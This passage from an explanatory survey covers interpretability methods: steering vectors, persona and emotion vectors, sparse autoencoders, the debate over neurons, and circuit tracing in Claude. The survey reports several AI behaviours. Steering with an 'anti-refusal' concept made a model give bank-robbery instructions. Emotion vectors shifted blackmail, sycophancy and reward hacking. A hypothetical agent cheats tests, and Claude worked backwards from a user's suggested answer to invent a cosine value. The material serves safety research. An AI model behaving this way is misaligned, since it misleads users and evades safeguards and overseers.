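A fixed vector pushes every activation the same way, whatever the user has asked. Zou and colleagues found it more effective to compute a new vector for each input, which they call a contrast vector. They run the model on the same text with two opposite instructions, take the difference between the activations at the layer they want to change, and add it to that layer's activations. This requires extra computation for every reply. Because a change at one layer alters the activations at the next, they also have to work through the layers in order and recompute the difference at each one.

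The third method does this extra computation during training instead. Low-rank representation adaptation, or LoRRA, keeps the model's original weights fixed and adds small trainable matrices to its attention layers. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W has about 16.8 million entries. An adapter replaces W with W + BA. If B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers.

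The target of the training is itself an activation. For an ordinary instruction and reply, the researchers compute the original model's activation h at a chosen layer and the contrast vector v for that text, and set the target to h + αv. They can also add a multiple of a fixed reading vector. Then they adjust A and B to shrink the distance

‖h_adapted − (h + αv)‖

over the positions of the reply. After training they can merge BA into W. The model then produces roughly the shifted activations by itself, and running it costs no more than before.

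A developer can adjust the strength of a vector added at run time, or leave it out, for each request, but a trained change applies to every user until someone undoes it. Training also copies any error in the contrast. If the two instructions differ in tone as well as honesty, the adapter learns the tone too.

### Vectors for character traits

Much of the work since 2023 has aimed to find vectors faster and for more concepts. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, require only a plain-language description of a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, explains how an automated procedure turns the description into contrasting material, records the activations with and without the trait, and takes the difference of the means. Adding the vector with a positive α strengthens the trait, and a negative α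 suppresses it. Developers can also use the vector for monitoring.

The textbook suggests a further use. Training a model on new data can shift its character in ways the developer didn't intend, and subtracting a persona vector might correct this afterwards without another round of training. Another team extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the five personality dimensions that psychologists call the Big Five, and combined them by addition:

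h′ = h + αv₁ + βv₂.

Adding v₁ and v₂ controls two traits separately only if the vectors are close to perpendicular. Otherwise, adding either one also changes the score for the other trait. Automation makes it easy to test many traits, but it also means that perhaps no one has looked closely at how the two sets of prompts differ.

### Five hundred concepts, and the choice of a token

In February 2026 Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues published the broadest of these studies in *Science*, following a 2025 preprint, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. They searched several models for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, areas of expertise, moods, fondness for particular places, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives two examples of what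 happened when they strengthened a concept. A vision-language model with "conspiracy theorist" strengthened was asked about the Blue Marble, the photograph of Earth taken from Apollo 17, and explained its origins as a conspiracy theorist would. When they strengthened "anti-refusal", a model that would normally have declined gave instructions for robbing a bank.

For a concept like this one, the team used 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. Instead of subtracting means, they trained a recursive feature machine on the activations. This algorithm fits a predictor f that tells the two groups apart. For each activation h it then computes the gradient ∇f(h), the direction in which a small change to h would alter the prediction most, and combines the gradients into a matrix:

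M = average of ∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ.

It uses M to give more weight to the directions that mattered, fits the predictor again, and repeats. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, which is the direction the predictor is most sensitive to overall. The predictor can be nonlinear, so it can use patterns that a difference of means would miss. The result is still a single direction, and steering adds it in the same way as before.

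The preprint reports that newer and larger models were more steerable. If this holds up, it is encouraging for people who hope to correct more capable systems this way, but equally so for people who want to remove those systems' safeguards. According to UC San Diego, the team tested only open models, not closed ones such as Claude.

Steerability is hard to compare between models, however, because it depends heavily on how researchers extract the vector. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, retested the 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B and varied only the token at which they recorded the activations. Every prompt to this model ends with the same four tokens, which introduce the assistant's reply: an opening header marker, the word "assistant", a closing header marker, and a line break.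 The table gives the share of concepts they could steer using activations from each token.

| Token | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
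| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

The earlier study used the closing marker throughout. With that marker, Llama takes on almost any mood but hardly any fear. It takes on more fears with the opening marker, so the closing-marker row alone understates how many fears Llama can take on.

With four tokens and 32 layers, there are 4³², or about 18 quintillion, ways to pick one token per layer, which is too many to try. Davarmanesh and colleagues use the model's attention to choose instead. Their prompts with the concept begin with an added sentence such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and at each layer they pick the token with the most attention to that sentence. They also replace the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention, because the added sentence may have little effect on some prompts. Finally, they steer only the layers where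 attention to the added sentence is significantly high. With all three changes, they could steer about 95% of the concepts.

So a failure to steer is weak evidence about whether a model represents a concept. The finding about newer and larger models is also less certain than it sounds, since a fixed choice of token may suit some models better than others.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

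Sofroniew and colleagues studied fewer concepts, but in a model that was among the most capable of its time and with more checks on what the vectors represent. They started from 171 emotion words. For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. To get a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over its stories from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then found the directions that accounted for half of the variation in activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and removed them from every vector, to reduce the influence of fluctuations unrelated to emotion.

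The resulting vectors were active even for text that didn't name an emotion. For example, the "sad" vector was active when a user wrote that their dog had died that morning. Similar emotions had similar vectors, and the main axis of variation, from unpleasant to pleasant, correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of the same words. The researchers give this last result little weight because they expect that a simple model of word meanings would show similar structure.

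To test cause and effect, they used 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping defraud elderly people. They offered Claude every pair in both orders, 4,032 choices in all, and turned the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The more strongly an activity's description activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its score tended to be (a correlation of 0.71), and for "hostile" the relation was reversed (−0.74). Then they steered on the descriptions of half the activities and left the rest unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude would otherwise choose half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after the "blissful" increase and 15% after the "hostile" decrease.

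The team repeated the experiment with 35 vectors, and the size and sign of each one's effect closely followed its earlier correlation (r = 0.85). That pattern wouldn't appear if strong steering in any direction simply disturbed the model's choices at random. But steering on the words that describe an activity may leave the model's preferences unchanged and only alter how it reads the description, as if the activity were more pleasant. The researchers also report that the vectors influence how often Claude engages in blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored to earn credit).

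They call these patterns functional emotions and say that the patterns do not imply any experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds only partial support even for the functional claim. Human emotions have variable signatures in the brain, unlike the consistent vectors in Claude. Human emotions also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas the vectors only affect what the model writes.

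A more practical limit for monitoring is that the vectors are local, tracking the emotion relevant to the current phrase, whoever it belongs to. The reading just before Claude's reply predicted the reply's emotional content better (r = 0.87) than the reading at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59), but the researchers found no direction that represents Claude's own emotional state throughout a conversation. To find out whether an agent had been "desperate" during a long task, someone would have to read the vector at many points and work out each time whose desperation it was tracking.

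### What a vector inherits from its prompts

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions whether the vectors stand for emotions or for the vocabulary of emotional stories. Sofroniew and colleagues had forbidden the story writer to use the emotion word or its synonyms. Their example for "desperate" describes a man who has lost his job, whose wife has left him and who faces arrest. The story is still full of words that often appear near "desperate". The critics decoded emotions from static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averaging these vectors over a text was enough to reproduce the evidence that emotions can be decoded, even on new topics and with the emotion words banned. In one test, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the score by only about one point.

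The original stories are not public, so the critics used their own texts, which tested the procedure but not Claude. The Tylenol result, where one digit separates a safe dose from a dangerous one, would also be hard to explain with a fixed vocabulary, and a fixed vocabulary does not account for the effects of steering. Still, the critics' result shows that success on held-out stories, even ones that never name the emotion, is weaker evidence than it seems.

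The problem is general. If the prompts with and without a concept also differ in some other way, the difference of means is a sum,

v = c + b,

where c comes from the concept and b from the accidental difference. More prompts of the same kind reduce random noise but leave b untouched. If the honest statements in an experiment are also more polite, a thousand of them will yield a very precise mixture of honesty and politeness. To get rid of b, researchers have to vary the prompts themselves or identify b separately and remove it, as Sofroniew and colleagues tried to do with neutral transcripts. They concede that some confounds probably remain.

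Even with clean prompts, one word can refer to several directions. In the three-number example, v came from statements made honestly or dishonestly. Suppose another team studies honesty by having the model admit or conceal its own mistakes, and finds w = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Both teams would call their vector "honesty", but v · w is only 0.36, so adding 0.5v raises the score along w by just 0.18. A model steered to make honest statements might still conceal its mistakes, and a detector built on v could miss the concealment. Sofroniew and colleagues found something similar in Claude, which has a separate representation for deflected emotion, such as staying outwardly calm in a situation that would normally provoke anger.

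*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that steering vectors generally work less well on prompts unlike those used to produce them. They transferred better when the model already behaved similarly in the two settings. This is a problem for correction, because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do. It is also a problem for long tasks, because the easiest honesty prompts to write are single sentences, which look nothing like the context of an agent that has spent the day editing files.

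## How mechanistic interpretability separates a model into parts

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability start from the model's parts, rather than from prompts about a concept as representation engineers do. The obvious part to try first is the neuron.

A neuron is one unit inside a layer's multilayer perceptron. For each token it computes a single number a from the current activation, and it adds a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. With n neurons, the perceptron's whole update is

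m = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ.

This has the same form as steering, except that the model itself computes the strength a from the text. If each neuron were active for only one recognisable concept, researchers could name each neuron's concept and then use the active neurons to work out what the layer had done.

### A neuron for cats and cars

Early attempts at naming neurons went badly. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The neuron was in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it appears to respond to several unrelated things.

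Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic's researchers rated neurons from a small one-layer model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

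Polysemantic neurons are of little use for supervising an agent. If the same neuron is active for both faked test results and French cooking, a supervisor cannot tell from a high activation whether the transcript needs review.

### Three features in two dimensions

The superposition hypothesis explains polysemantic neurons by a shortage of room. Suppose a model has only two numbers per token but three features to store. It can't give each feature a direction perpendicular to the others, because a plane has room for only two. It can, however, spread three vectors of length one evenly, at 120 degrees to each other:

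v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product of any two of these vectors is −0.5. When only the first feature is active, h = v₁, and the three readings h · v are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks contain a step called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. After that step the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which match the features' actual values.

When the first two features are active together, h = v₁ + v₂. Each feature's reading is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1, because the other feature interferes. If all three are active, the vectors cancel out and every reading is zero.

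The arrangement works only when features are rarely active together. If each of three features is independently active 1% of the time, more than one is active in about 1% of the cases where any feature is active. If each is active half the time, that share rises to 57%.

The same example illustrates polysemantic neurons if each of the two entries of h is treated as a neuron. The second entry is 0.87 when the second feature is active and −0.87 when the third is, so it responds to two unrelated features even though each feature has a definite direction.

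Real models have far more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/64, or 0.016, with either sign. If k other features are active at the same strength, their combined interference is typically about √k/64, which is 0.05 for ten features and 0.5 for a thousand. A model could therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, as long as few of them are active on any one token.

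### Training a second network to find the features

If models store features this way, researchers have to recover the directions without knowing how many there are or what they mean. They usually do this by training a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on activations recorded at one place in the model, without changing the model itself. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to decades of earlier work on sparse coding and dictionary learning.

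The first half, the encoder, turns an activation h into a much longer list f:

f = ReLU(Eh + b).

Each row of the matrix E scores one candidate feature, b shifts the scores, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from this list:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c.

The vectors d₁ to dₘ are the dictionary, one direction for each entry of f, and c is a constant. Training adjusts E, b, c and the dictionary to make the following loss small, on average over millions of activations:

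‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many entries at once, and the researchers choose λ to set its strength. Without the penalty, a long enough list could copy h perfectly and reveal nothing, for example by using one entry for the positive part of each number and one for the negative part. The researchers also keep each d at length one. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without using fewer entries, by shrinking the numbers in f and lengthening each d to match.

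In the three-feature example, an SAE that uses v₁, v₂ and v₃ as both its encoder rows and its dictionary turns h = v₁ into (1, 0, 0) and rebuilds it exactly. It turns h = v₁ + v₂ into (0.5, 0.5, 0), which rebuilds a vector in the right direction but half as long. The penalty also lowers feature values. If a single feature is active at strength 1 and the SAE gives it the value f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf. This is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the SAE gives 0.9 instead of 1. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest entries.

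Training produces numbered entries, which another language model usually names based on the passages in which an entry is most active and the output tokens it makes more likely. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, has an SAE with about 65,000 entries for layer 32 of the open model Qwen3-32B. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled entry 9058 "James Haley or names like James+last name". The site's display for this entry draws on 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Such a label is a hypothesis, and this one leaves unclear whether the entry represents one man or a pattern of names. The label also can't reflect any use of the entry that doesn't appear in those tokens.

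### From a toy model to Claude 3 Sonnet

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The model had only 512 neurons, and the dictionaries ranged from about 2,000 to 100,000 features, according to the explainer *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. The neurons had been incomprehensible, but each feature seemed to mean one specific thing, such as God.

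By mid-2024, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. Anthropic's team reported features from Claude 3 Sonnet in its online series of papers, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team called the work very preliminary and warned against reading too much into features that seemed relevant to safety, because a model can represent lies without "actually lying in the real world".

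Many features then looked less specific on closer inspection. A feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion.

### What the dictionaries get wrong

The loss itself causes some of the trouble. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "animal" and "dog", and both are active at strength 1 whenever a text mentions a dog. A dictionary with those two directions needs both entries to describe a dog, at a penalty of 2λ. Another dictionary might replace "dog" with a direction halfway between the two. It can describe the same activation with that entry alone, at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the second, whose "animal" entry is active for cats and horses but not for dogs.

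Researchers call this absorption, and it would be a serious fault in a monitor. If a dictionary had an entry for deception, and a more specific entry for faking test results had absorbed part of it, someone watching only the deception entry would miss the faked tests.

Features also split when researchers enlarge a dictionary. One entry for dogs may be replaced by several for different breeds, and no size is obviously the right one. The problem is worse if the model does not store a concept as separate directions. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects evidence that language models represent the days of the week and the months as loops and the years of history as a smooth curve. An SAE has to cover a curve with separate entries, and how many it uses depends largely on the size of its dictionary.

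Two training runs on the same activations can also produce different dictionaries, because each run starts from different random numbers. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failures of SAEs, along with duplicate features and dead features, which are never active. A feature that one team uses as a detector may have no counterpart in another team's dictionary.

Then there is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild,

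e = h − ĥ.

Researchers often report how much of the variation in activations the reconstruction ĥ accounts for, but the average error can be small even when the dictionary lacks an important feature. If a feature is active on only one token in a million, leaving it out barely increases the loss, so training only weakly favors giving it an entry. The dictionary could miss a concealed fault with a rare trigger for the same reason.

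A good overall score doesn't settle whether an SAE's features are real, because SAEs can score well by the usual measures on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers also have to choose the layer, the size of the dictionary and the strength of the sparsity penalty with little theory to guide them. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page that annotates a verse mocking the field, explains the verse's first jibe at SAEs as a complaint that training them is more art than science.

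Researchers still use SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour, but described two practical problems. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many features concern syntax or particular word choices. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program therefore averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages.

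In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answers 95. On this turn, the strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned arithmetic and digits, while the strongest feature of the turn-averaged SAE concerned incorrect answers in number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out a given turn from a set of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary features, which often identify a specific phrase.

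### More than one decomposition can fit

Even a perfect SAE would leave a harder problem, because different sets of features can produce the same activation. In the three-feature example, v₁ + v₂ equals −v₃, so the activation (0.5, 0.87) could mean that the first two features are present together or that a fourth feature, stored opposite the third, is present alone. The sparsity penalty favours the fourth feature, since the penalty is λ for that feature and 2λ for the other two together. But this preference is built into the method, and both explanations fit the activation exactly. Statisticians call a description non-identifiable if the data can't distinguish it from the alternatives.

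Circuits have the same problem. Suppose a coding agent writes code to trick the tests whenever either of two neurons is active, and both are active in every example that researchers study. When the researchers switch off the second neuron, the agent still cheats, so a circuit containing only the first passes as an explanation. A circuit containing only the second would pass too. If a developer removed only the first neuron to repair the agent, it would still cheat.

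Switching off both neurons would expose the redundancy, so further interventions can rule out many wrong accounts. But a circuit with 40 parts has about a trillion combinations to switch off, and researchers can try only a few of them. Barez and colleagues list the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem in the field. For practical purposes, two explanations can both be acceptable if they correctly predict what new interventions will do. The danger is that two explanations can fit every case so far but imply different repairs.

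The perceptron applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, so the neurons are parts of the model's own computation. The residual stream has no such natural units, because one could in principle rotate all its activations, and the weights that read and write them, without changing the model's answers. Researchers who study neurons therefore don't have to choose a dictionary size or worry about differences between training runs. Circuits built from neurons have also turned out about as sparse and faithful as circuits built from SAE features when researchers use the neurons' own activations. Earlier comparisons used the perceptron's combined output instead. These advantages would help little if most neurons were polysemantic, but Cammarata now disputes that they are.

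### The return to neurons in 2026

Cammarata, who had helped make the cat and car neuron famous, argued in October 2026 that he and others had misread it and that it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

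He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to also respond to related inputs during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

His experiments on InceptionV1 are better evidence than the new reading of one neuron. When he retrained the model with later improvements in network design, but with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller networks the neurons became coarser, with one car neuron covering many kinds of car, rather than combining more unrelated features as superposition predicts. This is strong evidence against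 superposition as the explanation for that model, which classifies images. A language model has to store a much wider range of facts, so it may need to share neurons more.

For language models he relies on preliminary audits, such as one of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can take positive or negative values, adding w or −w to the residual stream, and the audit treats the two ends as separate poles. It estimates that 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron that did one job at its positive end and an unrelated one at its negative end would count as two poles with one job each. By that standard, the second entry in the three-feature example counts as clean, although superposition produced it.

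Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation he counts and on what he treats as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly for voyages in general and for the steam engines of the period. It seemed to respond to unrelated text as well, until he noticed that the next word in many of those cases was "boat". His tool had analyzed only the preceding text. In another passage, which Zvi quotes, a neuron for "pr" also responded to encoded web addresses. When Cammarata decoded them, he found that they contained "pr" words.

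These are good detective work, but they also show the method's main weakness, which is that an interpreter who keeps looking can find a common thread in many odd collections. The jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress, because the models, tools and standards all differ. A fairer comparison comes from GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 of its neurons, chosen at random. Chance could shift that result by about four points, and a stricter definition of "one main meaning" might shift it much more.

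### Testing the descriptions

One remedy for loose interpretation is to write the description down and use it to predict something new. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper of 10 November, did this for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model runs only some of its perceptrons for each token.

They first tested whether weak activations matter by switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts on every run of the model. This raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The neurons had most of their influence in the top or bottom 3% of their range. Researchers can therefore concentrate on strong activations, where a neuron's function is usually clearer. But the 2.9% rise is an average, so it could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere or much worse ones on a few rare tokens, and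 rare cases are often the ones that matter for safety.

The researchers next sorted each neuron's activity by its role. They traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output in different contexts, then grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Counting modes this way leaves less room for imaginative interpretation than looking for a theme in the texts, because it depends on connections inside the model.

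Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A judge model that saw only a description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since a passage about Colorado is much harder to tell from one about Utah than from a recipe. In a more demanding test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that the judge predicted from the description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. The researchers could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions did not capture what the neurons respond to.

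Tigges and colleagues are more cautious than the original essay. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic and claim only that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also supported using neurons as units of analysis. They examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, so it appears to be polysemantic. In both contexts it adds the token "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. The automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John.

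A neuron always adds the same vector, up to sign and strength, so a neuron whose output represented two unrelated concepts would tend to add both at once, and later layers would have to separate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. But making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A developer who wants to correct one false belief would therefore have to find and change a whole group of neurons. Shone and Dunlap also tried using neurons as detectors and steering vectors.

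### What the sceptics dispute

In October, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The two November papers supplied measurements, although both come from groups with an interest in the method or close ties to a developer. Potts's other complaint, that the essay doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, is harder to answer with better labels.

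Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The Goodfire paper partly supports his criticism, since it drops the claim that every neuron has a single meaning and instead defines a neuron's function by its connections.

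He also doubts that neuron labels can ever provide a guarantee. As the Hindustan Times describes his worry, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a representation of socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but it illustrates a real difficulty. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and so about 47 billion pairs of them. Most pairs presumably never do anything of interest together, but a complete list of single-neuron labels would not show which ones do.

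Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, *Media Monitor* reports. His figure is not directly comparable with Cammarata's 90%, which is the share of neuron poles for which Cammarata can name a main job. A researcher might know the main jobs of most neuron poles without understanding how they work together.

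## Case studies that trace how a model reaches an answer

Researchers can learn how a model's parts work together by tracing how it reaches a single answer, without trying to explain the whole model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for doing this, and Anthropic's interpretability team applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

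### Building a substitute for the model

Perceptrons make tracing difficult because, after their nonlinear step, the output isn't a sum of separate contributions from the inputs. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate them. Like an SAE, it uses a few features at a time from a large dictionary, but it predicts from a perceptron's input what the perceptron will add to the residual stream, rather than rebuilding an activation. A feature that reads the stream at layer 5 can help predict the output of layer 5 and of every later layer, which makes the resulting circuits much simpler. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

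Researchers can replace every perceptron with the transcoder and run the resulting model by itself. They tested such a substitute for an 18-layer research model on varied prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The substitute's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of these prompts. The match may well be closer on ordinary text, because the test left out the easiest predictions. But a substitute that differs this often needs some correction before researchers can use it to explain the original's answers.

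The researchers make that correction separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the differences between the transcoder's predictions and the real perceptron outputs, and add them back as fixed terms called error nodes. They also copy the attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on each earlier one, and hold them constant. The correction guarantees that the substitute's output exactly matches the original's on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

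With attention fixed, the total input to each feature is a sum of contributions. An earlier feature with activation a contributes a × w, where w is the weight of its connection to the later feature. An attribution graph shows these contributions as connections between nodes, which represent features, input tokens, errors and possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning algorithm removes those with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour the graph explains by 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group related ones by hand under labels such as "Texas".

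### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first infer that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used an attribution graph to find out which.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to "say Austin" features. The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

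Researchers can use such a graph to predict the effect of changing a model's activations. In an example with invented numbers, the Texas features contribute 1.5 to "say Austin", the "say a capital" features contribute 1.2, and Dallas contributes 0.3 directly, for a total of 3. If a researcher reverses the sign of the Texas activations, their contribution becomes −1.5 and the total falls to 0. "Say Austin" should then switch off, while "say a capital" should stay active because it doesn't depend on Texas.

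So far the graph is a prediction about the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

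The researchers then traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps to places that aren't US states sometimes worked too, but the new features had to be activated more strongly.

This is good evidence that the model represents Texas on the way to its answer and that the step matters. It doesn't measure how much the shortcut normally contributes. The researchers pushed the Texas features below zero, further than they would go in ordinary use, which could overwhelm a shortcut that would have been enough to produce "Austin" on its own. Another gap in the evidence is that the California features might already carry some trace of "Sacramento". A later study, described below, tested for this.

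The researchers' technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the graph's predictions about direct effects before that layer are bound to succeed and don't test it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Because the model produces one token at a time, it could instead have improvised the line and chosen a rhyme only at the last word.

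When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The same intervention at any other token did not change the ending. The planned word also shaped the words before it. Claude's original line compares hunger to a starving rabbit, and the "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the next line end with the injected word 70% of the time.

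The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model sometimes improvises or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words. The plan also covers only a single line of verse. An agent's plan for a day of work would have to persist over thousands of tokens, and it might be partly written in the agent's notes, where a supervisor could read it.

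### When the explanation does not match the computation

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using several pathways at once. Some estimate that the sum is roughly 92, while another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

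Ameisen and colleagues tested the pathways by suppressing the features for the final 6. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The account is therefore roughly right but incomplete.

A second case would worry a supervisor more than a wrong account of how to add. Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, by 5. The user mentioned getting 4 by hand. Claude wrote down 0.8 for the cosine. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the user's answer by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Claude's response moved away from 0.8.

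Lindsey and colleagues then changed the answer that the user suggested, and Claude's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, Claude reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. A programmer who suspects an assistant of agreeing too readily could run this last check without access to the model's activations, since it only tests behaviour. The graph also shows where the suggestion entered the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they began with a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor often won't have.

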